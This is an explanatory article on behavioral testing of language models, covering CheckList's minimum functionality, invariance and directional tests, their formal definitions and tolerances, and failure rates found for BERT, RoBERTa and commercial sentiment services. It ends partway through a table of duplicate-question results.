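# Behavioral Testing of Language Models with Minimum Functionality, Invariance and Directional Tests

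## What is a behavioral test, and why is accuracy not enough?

Behavioral testing evaluates a language model by its outputs on inputs that a tester has written or edited to check a particular behavior. Suppose a company wants to know whether its program for judging customer reviews handles negation. A tester writes a few hundred short sentences such as "The food is not poor", runs the program on them and counts the wrong answers, without examining the program's internal workings. The method comes from software engineering, and its best-known version for language models, a procedure and tool called CheckList, dates from 2020. Behavioral testing supplements an older and more common measure, accuracy on a random sample of data, and most arguments for it concern what accuracy leaves out.

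### Held-out accuracy

Many of the models tested this way are text classifiers, which assign a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels a review positive, negative or sometimes neutral. Developers collect texts, have people label them, and let a learning algorithm adjust the model until its labels mostly match the human ones, so nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand.

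A model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorizing them, so developers hold back part of the labeled data. They train the model on the rest, then run it on the held-out part and report the share of correct answers, called held-out accuracy. For example, a model that labels 927 of 1,000 held-out reviews correctly has a held-out accuracy of 92.7%. This figure is easy to compute and to compare across models. It is also a good estimate of how often the model will be right on new texts from the same source.

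Users' texts rarely come from the same source as the training and test data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, points out that held-out data often have the same gaps and biases as the training data, so accuracy on held-out data can overstate how well the model will do in use. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from outside language, a pedestrian detector trained and tested only on pictures from sunny days. Its score does not measure how well it works in rain, or how well it detects wheelchair users if the pictures include none.

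Gaps shared by the training and held-out data can even raise the accuracy score. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) retells an urban legend about a tank detector that had learned only to tell bright photographs from dark ones. As long as brightness also matches the presence of tanks in the held-out photographs, the detector scores well without recognizing tanks.

Ribeiro and colleagues also object to reporting accuracy as a single number, because it doesn't show developers where the errors are or how to fix them, and it weights every example equally. If one kind of sentence makes up 2% of the sample, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most two percentage points. Similar accuracy can also hide differences between models. Yang and colleagues trained the same sentiment classifier 100 times with different random starting points. The resulting classifiers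 had similar accuracy on reviews of home and kitchen products, but their accuracies diverged on reviews from ten other categories.

### Negation in movie reviews

The clearest example in *Beyond Accuracy* uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of it. Both were trained further on a standard set of movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. BERT's accuracy on held-out sentences was 92.7%. About 18% of those sentences contain some form of negation, and on these BERT scored 91.5%. Judging by these two figures, BERT has little trouble with negation.

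Ribeiro and colleagues then wrote negation tests from templates, which are sentences with slots that a program fills from word lists. The failure rate is the share of these test cases on which the model's answer does not meet the stated expectation.

| Measure | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all held-out movie sentences | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Accuracy on held-out sentences with negation | 91.5% | 93.9% |
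| Failure rate on sentences like "The food is not poor." | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Failure rate on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Failure rate on sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 74.0% | 30.2% |

The two models differ by 2.4 points on the held-out sentences with negation, but by almost 78 points on sentences where the negation comes at the end. A developer choosing between them on accuracy would not have known about the larger gap.

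The change of subject from film reviews in training to airlines in the tests is unlikely to explain the failures, because BERT made no errors on short airline sentences without negation, such as "That cabin crew is extraordinary." In a further test, which the table omits, BERT failed 98.4% of the time on sentences like "This aircraft is not private", where the right answer is neutral. But its training data had only positive and negative labels, so that failure rate is weak evidence of how well it handles negation.

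The mismatch probably arises because a sentence can contain a negation without its sentiment depending on it. A classifier that skipped "not" in the invented review "This dull, lifeless film is not worth your time" would still label it negative, because "dull" and "lifeless" are enough. Such redundancy is common in natural text. The template sentences have none, so a classifier has to handle the negation to get them right consistently.

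This also limits the easier remedy of picking the relevant examples out of the held-out data and scoring them separately. The 91.5% is such a score. Yang and colleagues had a related problem when they sorted product reviews by keyword. "Not" and "n't" alone matched 51.6% of the reviews, and they found that such a large group gave them little information.

### Black boxes, unit tests and oracles

In software engineering, behavioral testing, or black-box testing, checks what a program returns for a given input without requiring knowledge of its internal structure. Ribeiro and colleagues take the idea from Boris Beizer's 1995 textbook *Black-Box Testing*. This approach is practical for language models because a tester can put the same questions to two models with different designs, or to a commercial service whose owner discloses neither the model nor its training data.

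They also borrow from the unit test, a small check of one specific thing that a piece of code should do. Kästner's example is a function that returns the next calendar date. A sensible tester picks the dates deliberately instead of at random. One ordinary date is enough, since it hardly matters whether it is the 3rd or the 15th of a month, and the remaining tests cover the 28th to the 31st, leap years, and invalid inputs such as month 13. Suppose the function gets only 28 February in leap years wrong. It would be right on more than 99.9% of random dates, but any programmer would still call it broken. Unit tests cover what the function is supposed to do, including in rare cases, whereas a random sample covers cases in proportion to how often they occur.

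A test also needs a way to tell a right output from a wrong one, which software researchers call an oracle. A calendar can serve as the oracle for the date function, but often no such reference is available. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys research on this problem. William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Elaine Weyuker later described "non-testable" programs, which have no known correct answer to check against because people write them to find that answer.

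One solution is to have a separate team write a second version of the program and compare the outputs, but this is expensive. Barr and colleagues note that when no automatic oracle is adequate, the last resort is a person who inspects the outputs one by one. Language model testing mostly relies on people in this way. Test text is easy to get, but someone has to read and label each piece.

### Metamorphic testing

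In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test a program without knowing the right answer. They observed that testers usually discard the test cases a program passes, and argued that these cases are useful for creating new ones.

One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. A bug makes it skip an element when it moves to the upper half. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, the program correctly returns position 6. An ordinary tester would record a pass and stop there. Chen and colleagues use the result to build two follow-up tests, one for each neighbor of 25. The program should find 18 at position 5 and 40 at position 7, but it finds neither.

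That list is short enough to check by eye. The method is more useful for problems where checking the answer is impractical. For example, it is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from A to B must be as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program returns different lengths for the two, at least one of them is wrong.

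The standard textbook example is the sine function. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say offhand whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

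A rule of this sort is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the usual definition. For a program *f* and two or more inputs, the relation is an implication from an input relation R<sub>i</sub> to an output relation R<sub>o</sub>:

R<sub>i</sub>(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R<sub>o</sub>(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

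In the sine example, R<sub>i</sub> is x₂ = π − x₁ and R<sub>o</sub> is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The tester starts with a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input so that R<sub>i</sub> holds, runs the program on both, and reports a failure if R<sub>o</sub> does not hold.

The relation between outputs can be something other than equality. Segura and colleagues describe a test of Google in which adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so Google passed. Programmers had checked mathematical identities in this way before 1998. According to Segura and colleagues, Chen and colleagues extended the method from identities to relations of any type.

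Passing such a test proves less than failing it. A program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the sine relation. Barr and colleagues therefore class metamorphic relations as partial oracles, which can detect some wrong outputs but cannot confirm that an output is right.

Metamorphic testing has a further weakness when the inputs are sentences. The sine relation is a theorem, but someone has to judge whether two sentences mean the same and should therefore get the same label, and people dispute these judgments. This may be part of why the idea took so long to reach language research. Cho and colleagues searched the literature from 1998 to mid-2024 for papers that applied explicit metamorphic relations to language systems, excluding those concerned only with fairness. They found 44, none from before 2018.

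### From test suites to CheckList

Language researchers had meanwhile independently developed something close to the unit test. *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes a European project that built collections of test sentences in English, French and German between December 1993 and March 1996, with around 5,000 sentences for each language. Each sentence isolates one grammatical phenomenon, using a small vocabulary and keeping everything else as simple as possible. Negation was one of the core phenomena. Many of the sentences are deliberately ungrammatical ("He the boy saw"), because a grammar checker should flag them.

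The project's industrial partner, Aerospatiale, ran the French sentences through a commercial grammar checker as a black box. The checker did well on agreement, badly on complementation (which objects and clauses a word requires), and often missed the ungrammatical items. Behavioral testers today look for the same kind of profile of strengths and weaknesses, rather than a score.

Then the approach fell out of use for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, speculate that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced it. It returned in the 2010s under the name "challenge sets", mainly for translation and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Isabelle and Kuhn (2018), in *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, ran theirs on Google Translate and DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018,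 so testing commercial systems from outside also predates CheckList. They write that the challenge-set approach supplements average scores on held-out text rather than replacing them.

CheckList combined these ideas. Testers start from capabilities, the broad skills a task needs, such as handling negation or names, and break each one into specific expected behaviors, or functionalities. They then write up to three kinds of test cases for these behaviors. The first kind is a simple labeled example, like a unit test. The other two are modeled on metamorphic testing and use edits to an input, which should either leave the output unchanged or move it in a stated direction. The tests for a task together form a test suite.

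CheckList differs from most challenge sets in two ways. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted the framework to carry over from one task to another, and they wanted its labeled examples to be easy enough that any competent system should get them right. Many challenge sets instead probe extreme or difficult cases, where failure is forgivable.

### Testing without a specification

The analogy with software is limited because machine-learned functions often have no exact specification to test against. A programmer who writes a function to compute tax deductions can consult the tax code, and a tester can check the function against the same text. Kästner contrasts this with a speech transcription function, described only as returning the words spoken in an audio file. That description doesn't specify which transcript of a mumbled sentence is correct, or how many mistakes are too many. Developers use machine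 learning in such cases because they cannot write the rules down. *The ML Test Score* (Nielsen, Salib and Sculley, 2017), a checklist of 28 tests and monitoring needs drawn from production systems, gives this as the reason specific tests are difficult to formulate.

The difference between language models and traditional software is easy to exaggerate. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, agree that the missing specification is a recurring difference, but add that software engineers have always worked with weak and wrong specifications. A behavioral test suite fits that tradition quite well because it is a partial specification that testers write after the fact, one expected behavior at a time.

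The missing specification changes how testers read a failure. In ordinary software, a single input that violates the specification is a bug. Developers expect even a good learned model to make some mistakes, so one wrong answer proves little. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a capability as a soft lower bound and use the failure rate to look for places where the model does systematically worse than it should. An 84.8% failure rate on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" clearly reveals such a weakness. RoBERTa's 7.2% failure rate on the same test is harder to judge, because whether it is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for and what happens when it is wrong.

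## How do the three kinds of test work?

CheckList arranges a test suite as a matrix, with capabilities as rows and the three kinds of test (minimum functionality, invariance and directional) as columns. For each cell, testers ask whether they can write a test of that kind for that capability. The matrix mainly helps testers think of tests, and the accompanying software turns each idea into hundreds of test cases.

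### Capabilities and test types

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to test and try them on sentiment analysis, duplicate question detection and reading comprehension. In duplicate question detection, a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. In reading comprehension, the model answers a question by picking out words from a short passage. The examples below come from their test suites.

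| Capability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "I despised that aircraft." is negative |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms and categories | "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?" are duplicates |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant additions | Changing "thanks" to "thakns" does not affect sentiment |
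| Named entities | People and places | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline does not affect sentiment |
| Fairness | Equal treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman." is neutral |
| Temporal order | Before and after, past and present | Asking about eating after 10pm is not the same as asking about eating before 10pm |
| Negation | "Not" and its relatives | "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." Who is a writer? Rebecca |
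| Coreference | What pronouns refer to | "Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser." Who is a journalist? Antonio |
| Semantic roles | Who does what to whom | "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" are not duplicates |
| Logic | Symmetry and consistency | Swapping the order of two questions does not affect whether they are duplicates |

Ribeiro and colleagues expect testers to add capabilities to the list as their own task requires. Testers also don't need to fill every cell of the matrix. In the sample matrix for Google's sentiment service, which has three rows, Ribeiro and colleagues filled six of the nine cells. Vocabulary has a test of each kind, but the directional cell for named entities is empty, presumably because swapping one city for another gives no reason to expect sentiment to rise or fall.

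The expected effect of an edit depends on the task. Changing a place name in a tweet should not change its sentiment, so this is an invariance test. Changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of two questions about population should make the pair non-duplicates, so this is a directional test. If the tester makes the same name change in both questions, it should not affect whether they are duplicates, so this is again an invariance test.

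This also holds for newer systems, such as the language models that many developers now use as judges to score other models' texts. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that adding relevant detail to a text should lower its score for concision but can raise its score for coverage. A tester therefore has to know what the score measures before choosing an expectation.

### Formal definitions

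Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, use one notation for all three types of test. A test case is a pair (X, b), where X is a list of one or more inputs and b is an expectation function. The function takes the model's predictions for all the inputs and returns 1 if the model behaves as expected and 0 otherwise.

A classifier's prediction ŷ is a list of probabilities, one for each label. For example, a sentiment model might output 0.38 for negative and 0.62 for positive. The expression argmax ŷ means the label with the highest probability, which here is positive.

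In a minimum functionality test, X holds a single input and the tester supplies the right label y:

b = 1 if argmax ŷ = y, otherwise 0.

Some tests accept more than one label. For "The food is not poor", for example, Ribeiro and colleagues accept either positive or neutral.

In an invariance test, X holds an original input and k edited versions of it. The model passes if its top label is the same for all of them:

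b = 1 if argmax ŷ₀ = argmax ŷ<sub>i</sub> for every i from 1 to k, otherwise 0.

An invariance test needs no label from the tester, because it only checks that the output stays the same. When the output isn't a label, the tester has to decide what counts as the same. Luz de Araujo and Roth give the example of a reading comprehension model that reports where in a passage its answer starts and ends. The passage is "Paul travelled from Chicago to New York", and the question is where Paul travelled to. If the tester changes "Chicago" to "Los Angeles", the right answer is still "New York", but it starts one word later. The old positions would now pick out "to New", so the test has to compare the text of the answers, not their positions.

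A directional test also has an original and one or more edited versions. Here the tester chooses a comparison function δ, which takes the two predictions and returns 1 if the change between them is acceptable:

b = 1 if δ(ŷ₀, ŷ<sub>i</sub>) = 1 for every i from 1 to k, otherwise 0.

For sentiment, Luz de Araujo and Roth use four versions of δ. In the table, c* is the label the model predicted for the original text.

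| Expectation | δ = 1 if | Typical edit |
|---|---|---|
| Not more negative | ŷ<sub>i</sub>[negative] ≤ ŷ₀[negative] | Add a positive phrase |
| Not more positive | ŷ<sub>i</sub>[positive] ≤ ŷ₀[positive] | Add a negative phrase |
| Not less confident | ŷ<sub>i</sub>[c*] ≥ ŷ₀[c*] | Add "really" or "very" |
| Not more confident | ŷ<sub>i</sub>[c*] ≤ ŷ₀[c*] | Add "a little" or "somewhat" |

All four conditions allow equality, so a model passes if its output doesn't change and fails only if the output moves in the wrong direction. The name "directional test" might suggest a stricter requirement.

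The other kind of directional test has a target label, as in the question pair about England and Turkey. The model passes if it predicts "not duplicate" for the edited pair, whatever it predicted for the original. Formally, this is the same as a minimum functionality test, except that the input comes from editing a real example.

The pass rate for a functionality with N test cases is the average of b:

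pass rate = (1/N) Σ b, and failure rate = 1 − pass rate.

The failure rate is the share of test cases that fail, and an invariance or directional case fails if any of its edited versions fails. The rate therefore depends on how many edits each case contains. Suppose a model changes its label on 5% of edits, independently of one another. The failure rate on an invariance test would be 5% with one edit per case, but 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten.

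Testers can also leave cases out of the count. In *CheckList*, the software's documentation, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain that an expectation function may return "None" when a test does not apply. A tester could use this to skip, for example, pairs where the model got the original wrong. The failure rate then covers only the remaining cases, so a reader needs to know the exclusion rule to interpret it.

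Combining a suite's results into a single score requires deciding how to weight the cases. The CheckList sentiment suite has about 68,000 minimum functionality cases, 9,000 directional cases and 8,000 invariance cases. If a tester pooled them, minimum functionality tests would determine 80% of the score, only because templates produce so many cases with little effort. Luz de Araujo and Roth instead calculate a pass rate for each functionality and average those rates, so each functionality counts equally however many cases it has. They also report the individual rates.

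### Filling templates

Testers can write cases from scratch or edit existing text. For writing from scratch, the main tool is the template. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples is:

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

The tester lists fillers for each slot in the template, and the software generates every combination (the Cartesian product). For example, the fillers might be "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. These produce 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", all with the expected label "negative". With ten fillers in each slot, the same template produces 1,000 sentences.

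The variety is useful because a model may handle some forms of negation but not others. A tester who wrote only three examples, all with "didn't", would miss a failure that occurs only with "can't say I".

A large set can be misleading, though, because a thousand sentences from one template all have the same structure. They test that sentence pattern much more than they test negation in general. The failure rate also depends on the word lists. If the model fails only on "can't say I", its failure rate is 50% when the list has two negations and 10% when it has ten. It therefore helps to check which fillers cause the failures as well as the overall rate.

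Every combination also has to be grammatical and keep its expected label. The software helps with some of the grammar, such as choosing between "a" and "an", so the same template can produce "Mary is a doctor from Afghanistan" and "Jordan is an accountant from Indonesia". It comes with lists of first and last names, countries, cities, nationalities, religions and words for sexual orientation. Some lists are grouped by country, so a tester can combine a German first name, surname and city. The names and places come from the database Wikidata, which Ribeiro and colleagues warn biases the lists toward names that appear on Wikipedia.

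For other slots, testers can get suggestions from a masked language model, which is trained to predict hidden words in a text. CheckList uses RoBERTa for English. Its suggestions for "I really {BLANK} the flight." include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, and can reuse the lists in other tests. Some slots need no sorting. The suggestions for "This is a good {BLANK}." include "idea", "sign" and "thing", and the sentence is positive with any of them.

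A masked language model suggests words that fit the sentence but may not preserve its meaning. In an example from the documentation, the model's top five suggestions for replacing "good" in "This is a good movie." are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". Two of these reverse the sentiment, and "horror" names a genre. A tester who put all five into an invariance test would record failures even where the tested model had responded correctly. To reduce this problem, the software can combine the suggestions with WordNet, a database of relations between words, and keep only the synonyms that also fit the context.

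### Editing unlabeled text

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so testers can run them on raw text. For sentiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used a collection of unlabeled tweets to airlines. A tester writes an editing function once, and the software applies it to every text in the collection.

One function in the documentation replaces the name John with Luke or Mark. It turns "John is a man" into "Luke is a man" and "Mark is a man", and the three sentences form one test case. The function returns nothing for "Mary is a woman", so that sentence produces no test case. Ready-made functions swap neighboring letters to imitate typos, change names and places, expand or contract phrases such as "isn't", and insert "not".

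Writing test cases from scratch gives the tester control over phenomena that are rare in real text or usually occur together with other clues. But it takes imagination, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that the resulting tests often have low coverage. Editing functions are harder to write, but each one yields many cases. Those cases also keep the hashtags, slang and mixed feelings of real tweets, which templates mostly lack.

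Invariance and directional tests use no labels, so they can reveal some errors but cannot confirm that a prediction is correct. For example, a model passes an invariance test if it wrongly classifies "@united the nightmare continues" as positive both before and after the tester changes "the" to "our".

A tester can apply an existing suite to any model by saving the model's predictions in a file, one line per input. The software is free, and other tools have since adopted the same three test types. The software no longer seems to be under active development. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, recorded no change to the code between January 2024 and April 2025.

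### Tolerances and neutral answers

Under the formal definition of an invariance test, any change of label is a failure. A two-label sentiment model changes its label when the probability of positive crosses 0.5, so even a tiny movement across that point counts. Ribeiro and colleagues relax this rule in their suites, where a model fails only if its label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1.

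BERT and RoBERTa learned only positive and negative labels, so their predictions count as neutral when the probability of positive lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

The invented pairs below show how these choices interact. The first column gives the probability of a positive label before and after an edit that should not change the prediction.

| Before → after | Two labels, no tolerance | Two labels, 0.1 tolerance | With neutral range, 0.1 tolerance |
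|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 → 0.49 | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.62 → 0.48 | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.72 → 0.60 | pass | pass | fail |
| 0.95 → 0.70 | pass | pass | pass |

In the 0.52 pair, the label flips from positive to negative, but the probability moves by only 0.03, so the model fails without the tolerance and passes with it. The label also flips in the 0.62 pair, but the probability moves by 0.14, which exceeds the tolerance. With the neutral range, however, both 0.62 and 0.48 count as neutral, so the label no longer changes and the model passes.

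The neutral range can also create failures. Both predictions in the 0.72 pair are positive under two labels, but 0.60 falls inside the neutral range, so the label changes and the model fails. The largest change in the table, from 0.95 to 0.70, passes under every rule because it never crosses a boundary. This kind of invariance test measures whether an edit changes the model's label, so it can miss a sizable effect on the model's confidence.

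The neutral range also affects minimum functionality tests. Suppose a model gives "The food is not poor." a positive probability of 0.40. With only two labels, that answer is negative and fails the test, but with the neutral range it is neutral and passes. The model therefore needs a probability above 1/3 instead of 1/2 to pass. The range also counts uncertain predictions as neutral, even though a model may be uncertain because a sentence is strongly worded but hard to interpret.

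Directional tests in the CheckList suites have the same tolerance of 0.1, but many of them ignore labels altogether. Suppose a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet. The positive probability should not rise, and the model fails if it rises by more than 0.1:

- From 0.30 to 0.36, the model passes, although it would fail under the strict definition of δ.
- From 0.30 to 0.45, it fails, even though a two-label model would call both versions negative.
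- From 0.62 to 0.48, it passes. This is the same movement that failed the two-label invariance test, but here it is in the expected direction.
- From 0.62 to 0.62, it also passes, although the insult had no effect.

A failure rate therefore depends on the tolerance and the neutral range as well as on the model, so two failure rates can be compared only if the testers used the same rules for both.

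A tolerance has an additional purpose when the outputs are partly random, as they often are with large language models. The same judge may give the same text two different scores on two runs. Ludwick and Hsiao allow for this with a noise tolerance ε. In one of their test cases, the base text is a bland description of a neighborhood energy program. The edited version adds a remark that the local association functions "at roughly the level of a daycare room" and needs material in very large print, with pictures. The remark is belittling but contains no profanity. The expected relation for a judge of toxicity is

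s<sub>edited</sub> ≥ s<sub>base</sub> − ε,

where s is the toxicity score. A judge that misses the insult completely, and gives both versions the same low score, satisfies this relation. The test catches only judges that rate the insulting version as clearly less toxic. To check that a judge notices this sort of insult, a tester would have to require a minimum increase, or write a minimum functionality test with a label.

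### What each type can miss

A classifier that always answers "positive" with probability 0.9 passes every invariance test, just as a program that always returned 0 would satisfy the sine relation. It also passes all four sentiment comparisons, because each allows equality. Among the directional tests, only those with a target label can catch it. Luz de Araujo and Roth produced a model close to this by training BERT only on invariance and directional tests.

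Minimum functionality tests usually expose a classifier that always gives the same answer, but a single test may not. All twelve sentences from the negation template have the label negative, so a classifier that always answers "negative" gets every one right. The suite also needs plain positive sentences such as "I love the food." A low failure rate on the negated sentences is informative only if the model also does well on the plain ones.

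Minimum functionality tests are deliberately simple, so a model that passes them may still fail to handle the same phenomenon in a long or complicated text. They also require someone to decide on every label. Invariance and directional tests don't need those labels and can use realistic text, which is a good reason to combine the three types.

Directional tests are less informative when a model is nearly certain of its answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that their BERT sentiment model had an average confidence of 0.97 on the CheckList suite, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to its predicted label. Confidence that close to 1 has almost no room to rise, so the model can hardly fail a test that says it should not become more confident. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that some of the directional tests are impossible to fail.

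The 0.1 tolerance makes this worse. Suppose a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet that the model rates as positive with probability 0.97. To fail, the model would have to raise that probability above 1.07, which is impossible. Nor can the model fail on any other tweet that starts at 0.9 or above. The test still works on tweets that the model rates as negative, because their positive probability has room to rise. But if the tester counts every tweet, those that cannot fail count as passes and lower the failure rate. The option to exclude cases would solve this part of the problem.

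A model's near-certainty also hides real effects. Suppose an added phrase triples the model's odds of positive sentiment. A probability of 0.50 rises to 0.75, but a probability of 0.97 rises only to 0.99. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that training methods that discourage extreme confidence might make directional tests more useful.

They also object that these tests confuse confidence with intensity. The probability of positive expresses how sure the model is that a review is positive, not how positive the review is. A model can reasonably be 99% sure about both "The food was good" and "The food was wonderful", and it may be less sure about an intense review because the wording is ambiguous. So a model may have understood "very" even if adding the word doesn't raise the probability, or lowers it slightly. They propose testing intensity only on tasks with numerical or fine-grained labels,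 such as ratings from one to five stars. This seems right, and it applies more to tests with "very" and "somewhat" than to tests that add a whole insult, where a large rise in positive probability is hard to justify.

Saturated outputs are also a problem with some newer models. Language models that answer in text often provide no probabilities, so a tester may ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven small models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, the models stated 95 or more on 91.7% of the answers that Cacioli could read automatically. Two models never went below 50. The study used one minimal prompt, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

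Larger models and better prompts seem to help. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested up to 18 models as judges. Hsiao warned the models about overconfidence and had them debate their own answer before scoring, which spread the scores more widely. Models released after 2025 lost little accuracy from this change, but older ones lost a measurable amount.

Before running any directional tests, a tester can check for saturation by looking at how the model's outputs are distributed. Cacioli treats the signal as unusable if a model gives fewer than three distinct confidence values, or if more than 95% of its values fall on the same side of 50. Ludwick and Hsiao list "dynamic range" and scores moving in the right direction as separate requirements that their tests cover.

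## What did the first CheckList suites find?

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three tasks, and in each they found models that did well on held-out data but failed simple tests. Their paper won the best overall paper award at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language processing. Its numbers are for models and services as they were in 2019 and 2020.

### Sentiment analysis

For sentiment analysis, Ribeiro and colleagues paid for access to Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend. They collected the results in November 2019 and got similar ones in April 2020. They also ran the same tests on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on movie reviews. Most of the test sentences are about airlines, and the texts they edited are real tweets, because the companies listed social media as a use for their services.

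The table gives failure rates in percent for 12 of the 17 published tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Add a random link or Twitter handle | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap one location for another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
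| Swap one person's name for another | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add a negative phrase, such as "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
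| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

Some of these failures were on very easy inputs. Google's service got 15% of short, plainly positive or negative sentences wrong. It also changed its answer on 20.8% of tweets when the tester replaced one place name with another. Amazon's service was the most sensitive to random links and handles, which are common in real tweets.

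Negation caused the most trouble. All three services failed at least 90% of cases when the negation came at the end of the sentence, or when a neutral remark separated it from the word it negated. Google's service also failed 76.4% of cases from the template that produced "I didn't love the food."

Microsoft's service failed only 9.0% of the time on tests such as "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes.", but 96.8% of the time when the answer was "No". This suggests that it reacted to words like "exceptional" and "fantastic" and ignored the answer. BERT showed a weaker version of the pattern, failing 3.6% of the time with "Yes" and 55.4% with "No".

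### Why the research models often did better

Two of the 17 tests require the answer "neutral". On the other 15, BERT and RoBERTa both had lower failure rates than Google's service. Microsoft's service beat BERT on four tests, all invariance tests. Ribeiro and colleagues call the research models' lead surprising, since the companies regularly test their services and improve them with customer feedback, while BERT and RoBERTa had learned the task from movie reviews alone.

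The difference in labels may explain part of the lead. The services can return "neutral", which could be a reasonable answer for "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional" because it contains both hatred and praise, but the test counts that answer as a failure. BERT and RoBERTa have only two labels and nearly always return one of them, so random guessing would pass about half the time.

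This doesn't explain the results on negation, however. For sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the test accepts both "positive" and "neutral", yet the services failed at least 90% of the cases. RoBERTa's 7.2% failure rate is therefore a real advantage. The companies may have been running older or cheaper models, but this is a guess because they did not disclose what they used.

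The research models failed most often on plain neutral sentences, at rates of 94.6% and 81.8%, mostly because they were trained with only two labels and saw no neutral examples. The services do give neutral answers, so Google's 7.6% and Amazon's 4.8% failure rates on the same sentences are ordinary mistakes.

BERT's 0.0% failure rate on added phrases like "You are lame" probably makes it look better than it is, because a tweet that it already rates as almost certainly positive cannot fail that test. Google's 34.6% failure rate is still a clear defect, since the sentiment score rose considerably after an insult in about a third of cases.

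### Duplicate questions

For duplicate-question detection, Ribeiro and colleagues tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on pairs of Quora questions. Their held-out accuracy was 91.1% and 91.3%, above human accuracy on the benchmark, but both models failed many simple tests.

| Pair of questions | Expected | BERT failure rate | RoBERTa failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" / "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" | Not duplicates | 78.4% | 78.0% |
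| "How can I become more optimistic?" / "How can I become less pessimistic?" | Duplicates | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" / "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" | Not duplicates | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| "What was Danielle Bennett's life before becoming an agent?" / the same with "after" | Not duplicates | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| "If Joshua and Chloe were alone, do you think he would reject her?" / the same with "she would reject him" | Not duplicates | 79.0% | 96.6% |
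| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Duplicates | 65.8% | 98.6% |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | Not duplicates | 97.4% | 100.0% |

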